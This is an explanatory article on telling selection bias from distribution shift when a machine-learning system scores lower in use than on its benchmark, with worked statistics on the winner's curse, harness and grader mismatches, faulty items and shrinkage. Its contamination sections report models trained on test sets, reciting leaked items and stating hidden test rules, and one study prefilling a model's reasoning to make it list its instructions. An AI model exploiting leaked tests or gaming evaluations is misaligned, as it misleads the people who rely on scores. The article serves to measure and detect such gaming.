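# Telling selection bias from distribution shift when a system does worse in use than on its benchmark

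## The gap between a benchmark score and performance in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. People who build or buy machine-learning systems use benchmarks to choose between candidates, which may be models, checkpoints (saved stages of one model's training), prompts, hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer fixes before training), or agent scaffolds (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps). The items whose scores decide the choice are called the selection set. Usually the team deploys the candidate with the highest score and finds that it does worse in use than it did on the benchmark.

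Part of that drop can come from choosing the system with the highest benchmark score. Any score on a finite set of items depends partly on luck, so picking the highest favours candidates that had good luck. Another part can come from distribution shift, where the benchmark and actual use differ in which inputs occur or in the right output for a given input. Both causes appear as a lower score in use than on the benchmark, but they need different fixes.

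The benchmark score is a system's average score over the benchmark's items, for instance the percentage it answers correctly. Performance in use is its average score, by the same rule, over the cases it will meet once people rely on it. Teams can't observe all of those cases, so they estimate performance in use from a sample that they log and grade. The gap is the benchmark score minus performance in use, so a positive gap means a drop. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reverses the sign, defining an "evaluation–deployment gap" as deployment minus benchmark. Its main example is a reanalysis of a randomised trial in which language models working alone from complete case descriptions identified the medical condition 95% of the time. When real users talked their case through with a model, the figure was 34%.

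### Why the best score is too high, and why a fixed system can score lower elsewhere

If each candidate's score is its true performance plus an error that averages zero, the winner's score is too high on average unless the truly best candidate wins every time. On any selection set, the winner scores at least as high as the truly best candidate, whose score averages out to its true performance over many possible sets. The winning score therefore averages at least the best true performance, which the winner's own true performance can't exceed.

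Selection bias is the average amount by which the chosen candidate's selection-set score exceeds its true performance on the same distribution, because the team chose it for that score. It is also called the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. It can arise even when every individual score is unbiased. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?* that each model's average on a leaderboard is an unbiased estimate until the models are ranked by it.

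In an example from Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper, quoted in the web entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Similarly, if three prompts each have a true accuracy of 75% and the selection set has 500 questions, luck moves each score by about 1.9 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will then average about 76.6%, which is 1.6 points too high. This assumes independent errors, but candidates that answer the same questions tend to be lucky together, which makes the bias smaller. Real differences in quality also make it smaller, and *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that the bias is largest when all candidates are equally good. Xu and colleagues compared 173 models on SWE-bench Verified,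 a set of 500 software-engineering tasks, and estimate that the leading score of 79.2% is about 0.9 points too high.

Distribution shift can cause a gap even when luck played no part in the benchmark score. Suppose a system that was not picked from a set of candidates answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. It scores 80% on a benchmark where three quarters of the items are easy, but 70% in use if only half the cases are easy, though the system itself has not changed. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark score depends on how the benchmark's items are spread over the range of difficulty.

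In that example only the mix of inputs changes, which is called covariate shift. The right answer to a given input can also change. A support assistant may get more questions about refunds than its benchmark contained (covariate shift), or the company may rewrite its refund policy, so that answers the benchmark marked correct are now wrong. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) calls the second kind outcome shift and writes the change in a fixed model's average loss as the sum of a term for each shift. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the same division and matches different interventions to the two shifts.

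### The three-term identity

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put these causes into one sum. They wrote it in error rates. In accuracies, with the signs turned so that a positive term means a drop, it reads:

$$A_S - A_{S'} = \underbrace{(A_S - A_D)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}} + \underbrace{(A_D - A_{D'})}_{\text{distribution gap}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error on the new data}}$$

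*S* is the selection set, and *A* with the subscript *S* is the system's score on it. *D* is the distribution behind the selection set, which one can picture as all the items that the same collection process might have produced. *D′* is the distribution met in use, and *S′* is the sample of cases from use that the team has graded. The identity holds whatever the true performance on *D* and *D′*, because each is added once and subtracted once. It also holds when *S′* is another new test set, as it was for Recht and colleagues, who collected new images for two well-known image benchmarks.

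The last term is the easiest to deal with. It is the random error that comes from grading a finite number of cases. With 200 graded cases and an accuracy near 70%, a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, which is enough to create or hide a moderate gap. With 10,000 cases, the interval shrinks to within 1 point either way. The error averages zero because nobody used *S′* to build or choose the system.

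The distribution gap compares two true performances of the same fixed system, so chance does not affect it. It is zero if use and benchmark follow the same distribution, and it can be negative if the tasks in use are easier than those in the benchmark. In the medical trial, Raman and colleagues attribute 12 of the 61 lost points to replacing doctor-written case descriptions with patient-written ones, and 19 more to replacing the single prompt with a conversation. The size of each step depends on the order of the replacements. They attribute the remaining 30 points to differences between the conversation and the outcome, chiefly that users, not the model, made the final decision. That last part is hard to call a shift in inputs, because the two scores measure different things.

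The adaptivity gap is the selection-set score of one system minus its true performance on the benchmark's own distribution. It includes more than selection bias. Selection bias is an average over many possible selection sets, whereas the adaptivity gap belongs to one system on one set, so it also includes the luck of that particular set. It also includes contamination, meaning benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data or within reach during the test. Recht and colleagues count training directly on the test set as the extreme case and tuning hyperparameters on it as a milder one. A developer who reads the failed items, edits the prompt and keeps the edit if the score rises is also choosing between candidates, and the effect can build up over successive edits. Hu and Tang (2026) automated this cycle in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, with language models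 rewriting their own instructions and keeping versions that scored better. With a selection set of only 16 items, the score on that set at the end of a full run was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

If developers finalize a system before seeing any benchmark score, and its training data does not include the test items, its adaptivity gap is due only to chance and averages zero. Such a system can serve as a fixed comparator, because its scores across test sets show how much results change without selection. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, includes such a comparator. Agents work against development cases and then face hidden ones. The paper warns that a raw difference between the two "is not evidence of overfitting", since harder hidden cases or scoring differences could also produce it. On one building-design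 task, the agents lost 0.107 more reward between the two sets than the best-known designs, which served as the comparator (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set, so the comparator only partly separated overfitting from differences between the sets.

### Why two numbers cannot name the cause

If a system scores 80 on the selection set and 70 in use, and we ignore sampling error, the identity has one known quantity, the drop of 10, and two unknown gaps. Any pair of gaps that adds up to 10 fits the data equally well. Recht and colleagues write that in their own setting it is "unclear how to disentangle the adaptivity and distribution gaps" for a single model.

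Measuring the system's score on fresh same-source items separates selection bias from distribution shift. These items are drawn at random from the source of the selection set, and nobody has used them for training, tuning or choosing the system. The score on them estimates true performance on *D*, the missing value between the benchmark score and performance in use.

| Selection set | Fresh same-source items | Use | Adaptivity gap | Distribution gap |
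|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 71 | 70 | 9 | 1 |
| 80 | 79 | 70 | 1 | 9 |
| 80 | 75 | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 82 | 70 | −2 | 12 |

A score of 71 on the fresh items means that nearly all of the drop happened before the inputs changed, while a score of 79 means that nearly all of it happened afterwards. The last row is less intuitive but quite possible, because a chosen system can still have scored low by chance on the selection set. The shift then lowers the score by more than the whole visible drop.

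The score on fresh items has its own sampling error. With 1,000 items, the 95% interval is a little under 3 points either way, so 71 and 79 are easy to tell apart. With 50 items, it is about 12 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish those scores reliably.

A score of 71 also doesn't prove that selection caused the 9-point gap, because an adaptivity gap can have other causes. Choosing the best of ten equally good candidates on 500 items adds about 3 points on average at this level of accuracy, even if their errors are independent. Most of the 9 points would then need another explanation, and contamination would be the first to consider.

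According to Recht and colleagues, the cleanest way to get fresh items is for a benchmark's makers to collect more than they need, split the collection at random, and keep one part hidden for years. The researchers knew of no such reserve for the benchmarks they studied, so they made rebuilt test sets by repeating the original collection procedure. Repeating a procedure may not reproduce the distribution, so a lower score on a rebuilt set can still come from either selection bias or distribution shift.

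### Two meanings of "selection bias"

The term "selection bias" appears in two bodies of work that have little in common. One is about choosing systems and uses the term as defined above. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) use it for the optimistic scores that result when researchers tune a model's settings on a finite sample and then report performance without treating the tuning as part of the fitting. They found that the effects of such over-fitting were often as large as the differences between the learning algorithms being compared.

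The other body of work is about choosing data. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, use "selection bias" for a process of selecting training data that leaves a dataset unrepresentative of the target population, and they list it as one of three main categories of distribution shift. In their formal definition of the individual form, the inputs differ between source and target while the relation between input and label stays the same. Their example is an image classifier that learns chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. An older and clearer name is sample selection bias. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) describes a common form, in which points follow the test distribution but the learner receives only some of them, and credits the pioneering work to the economist James Heckman in 1979. Moreno-Torres,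 Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, treat sample selection bias as a cause of shift rather than a kind of shift. They give the example of credit scoring, where a lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so those applicants are missing from the data for the next model.

One benchmark can have both kinds of selection bias. For example, a firm might build a test from support tickets its staff closed within a day, then pick the best of twenty prompts on it. Leaving out the slow tickets causes sample selection bias, which adds to the distribution gap if those tickets are harder. Picking the top prompt causes selection bias in the first sense, which adds to the adaptivity gap. The standard remedy for sample selection bias is to reweight the data to resemble the target, but this doesn't correct for how much luck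 raised the winning prompt's score.

### What each diagnosis calls for

Selection bias is a measurement error, so better measurement reduces it. The team can compare fewer candidates or use a larger selection set. Xu and colleagues show that, for closely matched models, the bias falls with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. The team can also keep its choice and correct the score, either by calculation or by testing the winner on fresh items. The top scorer is often still the right choice. If all candidates were scored on the same items and the team knows nothing else about them, only the forecast of the top scorer's performance needs to be lowered.

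None of this reduces a distribution gap. Ten times as many items from the same source would only give a more precise estimate of performance on the wrong distribution. The team needs test items that resemble the work, or a system that handles the work better, and here the original choice of system may well be wrong. The system in the earlier example gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, and a rival might get 84% and 64%. On the benchmark, where three quarters of the items are easy, the first system wins by 80% to 79%. In use, where half the cases are easy, the rival would have scored 74% and the first system 70%. These are true averages, unaffected by chance, so correcting for the winner's curse would not have changed the decision.

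## Checking that the two scores measure the same thing

The three-term identity assigns a drop to the right causes only if every score in it comes from the same system and the same scoring rule. If something else changes between the benchmark and use, the identity still holds, but the effect of that change is counted in one of the two gaps, as selection bias or distribution shift. Which gap depends on how the team scored its fresh same-source items. Suppose a system has a search tool on the benchmark but not in use, and losing the tool lowers its score by 6 points. If the team leaves the tool on for the fresh items, the loss appears between the fresh items and use, so it looks like distribution shift. If the team turns the tool off for the fresh items, as in deployment, the loss appears between the selection set and the fresh items, so it looks like selection bias.

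### The same system

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents the items, carries information from one step to the next and collects the answers. In September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses on the same day, using ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports a score of 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

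The two runs also differed in reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons before it acts. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the run that scored 62.7% used maximum effort and the one that scored 99.9% used high effort. But Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with effort set to none, so nearly all of the difference comes from how the harness handles context. OpenAI saw the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes that improvement to retained reasoning and condensed conversations.

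A team that chose Astra for its 99.9% score and then ran it with the Standard harness would see the score fall by 37 points on the same games, without any selection bias or distribution shift. Using different harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. TNW found that a widely repeated comparison, which it had also published, took Astra's 99.9% from the adapter and Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so readers have to check which one produced each score.

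The safest approach is to choose between candidates in the configuration that will be deployed, with the same model version, prompt, tools, effort setting, context management and time limits. If that is no longer possible, the team can run the chosen system in both configurations on the same items and subtract the difference in scores from the drop. Both runs should be new, because the original winning score may have been partly luck, and a repeat can score lower for that reason in either configuration.

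### The 37% gap for enterprise agents

Vendors quote a figure that also comes from comparing two different systems. Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* claims that enterprise agents show a 37% gap between lab benchmarks and real-world deployment. The figure comes from Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), but Mehta did not measure the gap, and none of the paper's scores comes from production. Mehta tested six agents on 300 benchmark tasks and asked 15 people who lead AI deployments to rate how ready the results were for use.

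Mehta cites a technical report from Amazon Web Services for the 37%, but names the wrong authors. Shu, Das and colleagues (2024) wrote the report, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, and they had no production data either. They compared a single agent with a team of agents under a supervisor, on 30 handwritten scenarios in each of three fields. Language models played the users and simulated the tools. The team succeeded in 90% of scenarios in every field, while the single agent succeeded in 80% on mortgages, 60% on travel and 53% on software.

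The 37-percentage-point figure is the difference between 90% and 53% in the software scenarios. It compares two designs in the same laboratory, and the same comparison for mortgages gives 10 points. It is not evidence of a gap between benchmarks and deployment, or a basis for estimating one.

### The same rule for success

On a coding benchmark, success usually means that a code change passes a set of automated tests. In use, the project's maintainers decide whether to accept the change, and they may reject working code because it is hard to read or duplicates something they already have. If a team compares test results on the benchmark with acceptance rates in use, the drop caused by the maintainers' stricter standard looks like distribution shift. The team can check for this by applying both standards to the same work, for instance by asking maintainers to review a sample of the solutions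 that passed the benchmark's tests.

Shu and colleagues did something similar for conversations. Their usual grader was a language model that checked each conversation against a list of statements that had to be true. For 90 conversations, they also asked human annotators to judge success without seeing the list. The success rates were 87% from the language model and 93% from the annotators on travel, 90% and 97% on mortgages, and 77% and 73% on software. These differences of 4 to 7 points amount to only one or two conversations per field, since each field had about 30.

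Two graders can give similar average scores while applying different rules. On the software scenarios, the automatic judge passed the supervising agent in 90% of conversations and the annotators passed it in 87%, but they agreed on only 77% of the conversations. If there were 30 software conversations, the judge failed three, the annotators failed four, and they never failed the same one. A team could see almost no gap between two such scores and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

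### The same unit of measurement

A score can count single attempts or repeated ones, and single steps or whole tasks. Mehta cites results from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, in which agents based on GPT-4 succeed on 60% of single attempts but succeed eight times in a row only 25% of the time. A company that measures single attempts on its benchmark but eight-in-a-row success in use would see a drop of 35 points from this difference alone. Mehta's name for the eight-in-a-row rate, "pass@8", can add to the confusion, because in most work on code generation it means at least one success in eight attempts.

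In Mehta's results, one agent scores 70.3% on single attempts and 72.8% on eight in a row, which would be impossible if both scores covered the same tasks. The first covers all 300 tasks, while the second covers a sample of 60.

Scores for parts of a task are usually higher than scores for the whole. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tests groups of agents that each have a separate role in a company's workflow. Strong models often average above 80% within a role, but most tested models complete fewer than 50% of whole tasks. The paper attributes the difference to poor coordination between agents. Some of the difference is arithmetic, since a task that needs four independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only 41% of the time.

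Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, measured this effect in algorithm selection, where a program picks the algorithm likely to do best on each problem. Some selectors first choose a family of algorithms and then one member of that family. Researchers often score the first stage as if the second always picked the best member, but the deployed system uses a learned rule that sometimes picks a worse one. The component score minus the end-to-end score is the average performance lost through those worse picks, so it can never be negative. On five public benchmarks, with performance on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.012 to 0.13.

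This can also change which system looks better. A selector that picks directly from all the algorithms has no second stage, so dropping the assumption doesn't change its score. On PROTEUS-2014, a benchmark of constraint-solving problems, the two-stage selector's lead over such a direct selector shrank from 33 points to 20. The lead changed sign in four of ten comparisons, though three of those four end-to-end margins were small. Dropping the assumption lowers the two-stage selector's score on any set of test problems, so a team that compared a component score on the selection set with an end-to-end score on fresh items would mistake the drop for selection bias.

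### Valid items

Some benchmark items mark correct answers as wrong. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 software problems and keeping 500. In February 2026 it audited 138 of the 500, all problems that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that could fail a correct solution. That rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because problems that a model fails are more likely to be faulty, but these roughly 82 problems alone make up 16% of the 500. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that a later OpenAI audit found serious faults in about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI had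 recommended.

Faults of this kind lower the benchmark score, so they can hide a real drop. A system that solves 80% of valid problems would score only 67% on a 500-item benchmark if 82 of the items rejected everything it submitted. On fresh items with sound tests it would score 80%, so the adaptivity gap would appear to be minus 13 points. An error that large could hide a substantial selection bias. If the faults are in the fresh items instead, perhaps because the team wrote their tests in a hurry, a system with no selection bias will seem to have a lot.

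To correct for faulty items, reviewers should check the benchmark items and the items from use by the same standard, then recompute both scores on the valid items. They should not choose which items to check by looking at one system's failures. Checking only the failures can find tests that are too strict but will miss tests that accept wrong answers, so removing the faulty items found this way can only raise that system's score.

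### Contamination

Contamination can make the benchmark score too high even when the system, scoring rule, unit and items all match. Like selection bias, it adds to the adaptivity gap, but it can also affect a system that nobody selected.

Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately contaminated small language models by training them on the public test sets of HELM-lite, a collection of ten benchmarks. The models all had under 250 million parameters. One trained on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scored 89.7% on it. The best score on the public leaderboard was 80.9%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model. The small model scored below 3% on the nine test sets it had not seen.

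A normal model's score would not fall this far. Three of the small models scored exactly 0% on unseen four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, so they were probably not answering in the right format. A capable model that had memorised some items would drop only to its real ability on unseen ones. But the experiment shows that contamination alone can put a weak model at the top of a leaderboard. A larger selection set does not help if the model has seen all of it.

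One way to test for contamination is to compare a model's accuracy on items published before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Lower accuracy on the newer items suggests the model had seen some of the older ones. It could also mean the newer items are harder or cover different subjects, which is distribution shift. Harder items are a poor explanation if several models with different cutoffs each do worse after their own cutoff rather than all after the same date. The test misses contamination when a developer adds newer material in a later stage of training, or when an agent can look up the answers online during the test.

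Another approach is to change the items. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), alters the requirements or the starting code of 89 tasks from an existing software benchmark and updates the tests to match. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of about 13 and 16 points are consistent with the models being over-familiar with the original tasks, but they would also appear if the changes made the tasks harder for every model. Testing a system known not to have seen the originals would help distinguish these explanations. Lighter changes, such as rewording the question, avoid adding difficulty but detect less memorisation, because a model may still recognise a question whose solution it has memorised.

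A more direct check is whether a model knows something it could only have learned from the test. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, uses hidden tests to check each result. Qin and colleagues looked for cases where a model stated a hidden rule that appeared nowhere in its instructions. While solving tasks normally, Kimi-K3.1-Pro did this on 9 of 63 tasks and its predecessor, Kimi-K3, on 1. When the researchers wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to lead it into listing its instructions, the counts were 34 and 6 out of 66.

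In one task, which asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model might have guessed the ranges, which are standard in textbooks, and because an automatic judge did the counting. In a separate experiment, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old rule, which is harder to explain by guessing. These checks detect only what a model states or acts on, so they can miss a model that benefits from leaked tests.

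### Recited test items in 20 benchmarks

In their main study, from November 2026, Qin and colleagues looked for recited test items in four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not trained further as assistants. Earlier methods checked whether test items were unusually easy for a model to predict, or whether the model could complete a question from its first half. The researchers point out that some text is easy to predict without memorisation, and that the first half of a question reveals a lot about the rest.

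They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set that were not in the prompt. An item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer, apart from differences in capital letters and spacing. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution. One model wrote out four consecutive problems from HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, including a spelling mistake from the original.

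The table shows the share of items each model recited on four of the 20 benchmarks. OpenBookQA has questions on elementary science, GSM8K on school arithmetic and GPQA-Main on graduate-level science. The last two columns give average scores over all 20 benchmarks, before and after the researchers marked every recited item wrong. They call the adjusted result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenBookQA | GSM8K | GPQA-Main | Original average | Anti-Hack average |
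|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 34.6% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 0% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. The recitations are strong evidence that it trained on test items, but the Anti-Hack score does not estimate how well it would have done had it not trained on them. The score counts every recited item as one the model could not have solved, though it probably could have solved many of them.

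The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the leaks raised ERNIE's scores. On GPQA-Main, ERNIE answered 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the others, which is close to the 48% to 51% that the other three models scored on the whole benchmark. If ERNIE would have scored 50% without the leaks, they added about 9 points to its score of 59%, whereas its Anti-Hack score is 26 points lower than its original score. On GSM8K, ERNIE got 92% of the recited questions right and about 86% of the rest, which suggests that the leaks added around 5 points, but its Anti-Hack score is 74 points lower. These estimates would be too low if ERNIE had also memorised questions that it did not recite, and too high if the recited questions were easier than the rest.

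The strict matching rule misses some leaks. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the matching solution for only 6.1%, so the Anti-Hack score barely lowers its result there. The rule can also flag leaks where there are none. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models "recited" 13% to 14% of it. Qin and colleagues say these matches are not evidence of leakage, but they still deduct them, which accounts for about half a point of each model's reduction.

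A result of zero doesn't rule out contamination, because a model may have learned from an item without being able to reproduce it word for word. The method also requires a model that will continue plain text past its answer. Many companies offer their models only as finished assistants, so their customers usually have to rely on new or altered items, or on a private set that the model's developer has never had.

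## How much selection alone can inflate a score

Once a team has matched the two scores and ruled out contamination, only selection bias and chance remain in the adaptivity gap. Before collecting any new items, the team can estimate the likely size of the selection bias from the number of candidates, the number of items, and how often the candidates get the same items right and wrong.

### Equally good candidates

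Suppose that *K* candidates all have the same true accuracy, *A*, and that each one's score is *A* plus an independent error. On a few hundred items, these errors are close to normally distributed. Their standard deviation, *s*, is the standard error of a single score. For right-or-wrong items it equals √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of items. Each error is then *s* times a standard normal variable (one with mean zero and standard deviation one), and the winner's error is *s* times the largest of *K* such variables. On average, the winning score is too high by

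$$s\,E_K, \qquad \text{where}\quad E_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx .$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and φ is its density. The largest of *K* draws falls below *x* only if all of them do, which has probability Φ(*x*)^*K*. The derivative of that probability is the density of the largest draw, and the integral gives its average, *E_K*. This is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. In a spreadsheet, the standard normal quantile at (*K* − 0.375)/(*K* + 0.25) is within 0.03 of *E_K* for any *K* from 2 to 10,000.

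A common shortcut replaces *E_K* with √(2 ln *K*), but this is an upper bound. The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive *t*,

$$e^{t E_K} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max Z}\big] \;\le\; K e^{t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives *E_K* ≤ (ln *K*)/*t* + *t*/2, and this bound is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *K*). The second inequality replaces the largest of the *K* terms with the sum of them all. When *K* is small, the losing candidates make up a lot of that sum, so the bound is loose. It is 62% too high for four candidates, 33% for sixteen, and still 11% for 10,000.

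If sixteen candidates each have a true accuracy of 70% and are scored on 400 items, the standard error of each score is 2.3 points, and the winner's score will be about 4.0 points too high on average. The shortcut would give 5.4 points, so a team that used it would wrongly attribute more than a point of the drop to selection.

Candidates scored on the same items usually have correlated errors. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to that candidate. The shared part averages zero and shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate is selected. Selection bias therefore comes only from the specific part, which has standard deviation *s*√(1 − ρ), and the bias is *s*√(1 − ρ)*E_K*. At a correlation of 0.6, the bias in the example falls from 4.0 points to 2.6.

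A team can estimate ρ from the results on individual items. Two candidates agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. If both have accuracy *A*, they agree on a share 1 − 2*A*(1 − *A*)(1 − ρ) of the items. At 70% accuracy, independent candidates would agree on 58% of items, and candidates with a correlation of 0.6 would agree on 83%.

| Candidates | *E_K* | √(2 ln *K*) | Selection bias, independent errors | Selection bias, correlation 0.6 |
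|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 1.3 points | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 2.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 5.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 7.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 8.8 points | 5.6 points |

The last two columns are for 400 items and 70% accuracy. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, so a rough count is good enough. A team that remembers sixteen prompts but tried a hundred will underestimate the bias by less than 2 points.

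### Whether selection can explain a 10-point drop

Suppose the winner of the sixteen candidates scores 10 points lower in use than on the selection set. On average, selection explains about 4 points of that drop if the candidates' errors are independent, and about 2.6 if they correlate at 0.6. For selection alone to produce an average drop of 10 points, the team would have needed about 90,000 equally good, independent candidates. Something else probably contributed, but 4.0 and 2.6 are averages, and selection may have inflated this winner's score by more or less.

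With independent errors, the winner's score would be between 1.9 and 6.8 points too high on 95% of selection sets. With a correlation of 0.6 between the errors, the range is from about 1 point too low to 6.4 points too high. Correlation lowers the average inflation but widens the range, because the error that all the candidates share remains in the winner's score.

The score in use also has sampling error. If the team has graded only 200 cases from use, the 95% range for a drop caused by selection and chance alone extends to about 11 points with independent errors, or 10 with correlated ones. A 10-point drop is then weak evidence of another cause. With 2,000 graded cases, the limit is about 7 points either way, so a 10-point drop clearly needs another explanation.

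### Candidates that truly differ

When some candidates are truly better than others, the bias is smaller than the formula gives. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. The bias falls from 0.85 standard errors when the options are equal to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. At a spacing of one standard error, the best option scores highest 73% of the time. The 0.54 and 0.21 come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, and replace the original paper's 0.22 and 0.05, which were much too low.

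A team doesn't know the true differences, but it can estimate their overall size. Scores vary between candidates partly because the candidates differ and partly because of noise. Subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance leaves an estimate of the true variance, τ². The team can then pull each score towards the average of all the scores:

$$\text{shrunk score} = \alpha \times \text{score} + (1-\alpha)\times\text{average score}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

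This is shrinkage, a simple form of the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler recommend. If the true accuracies follow a normal distribution with variance τ², the shrunk score is the best forecast of a candidate's true accuracy given all the scores. Choosing the winner uses only those scores, so the forecast is still right on average for the winner.

Suppose the sixteen scores average 70%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the winner has 76%. The observed variance is 9 and the noise variance is 5.25, which leaves a true variance of 3.75. The ratio of true to observed variance, α, is then 0.42, and the winner's shrunk score is 72.5%. If the candidates' errors correlate at 0.6, only the noise they don't share makes their scores differ. That noise has a variance of 2.1, so α rises to 0.77 and the shrunk score to 74.6%. A team that ignores the correlation will shrink the winner's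 score too much.

Shrinkage doesn't change the order of candidates with the same standard error, but it can when they answered different numbers of items. Suppose one candidate scored 80% on 50 items and another scored 78% on 1,000. If the average across candidates is 70% and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, the shrunk scores are 73% and 77%, so the second candidate is the better choice.

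### Candidates built from earlier scores

So far we have assumed that the list of candidates was fixed before anyone saw a score. In practice, developers look at the scores before building the next candidate. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that this can inflate a score much more than picking the best from a fixed list does.

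For example, suppose a test has 400 yes-or-no questions and 100 programs guess at random. The best of them will score about 56%. A developer could instead reverse the answers of every program that scored below 50% and then have all 100 vote on each question. Each program now does slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote adds those advantages together. The combined system scores about 65% on the test, although it would get only 50% on new questions. The developer has used 101 scores, for which the formula for equally good candidates gives a bias of about 6 points, but the actual bias is 15 points.

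If *K* candidates are fixed in advance and scored on *n* right-or-wrong items, the error in the worst-affected score is on the order of √(ln *K*/*n*). A developer who responds to each score might have built many other candidates if the scores had come out differently. Each score can take *n* + 1 values, so even a developer who follows strict rules could reach up to (*n* + 1)^(*K* − 1) different final candidates. Replacing *K* with that number gives a bound of roughly √(*K*/*n*), apart from a logarithmic factor. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 therefore doubles the number of items needed for a given accuracy if the list is fixed, but multiplies it by about 100 if the developer adapts in the worst possible way.

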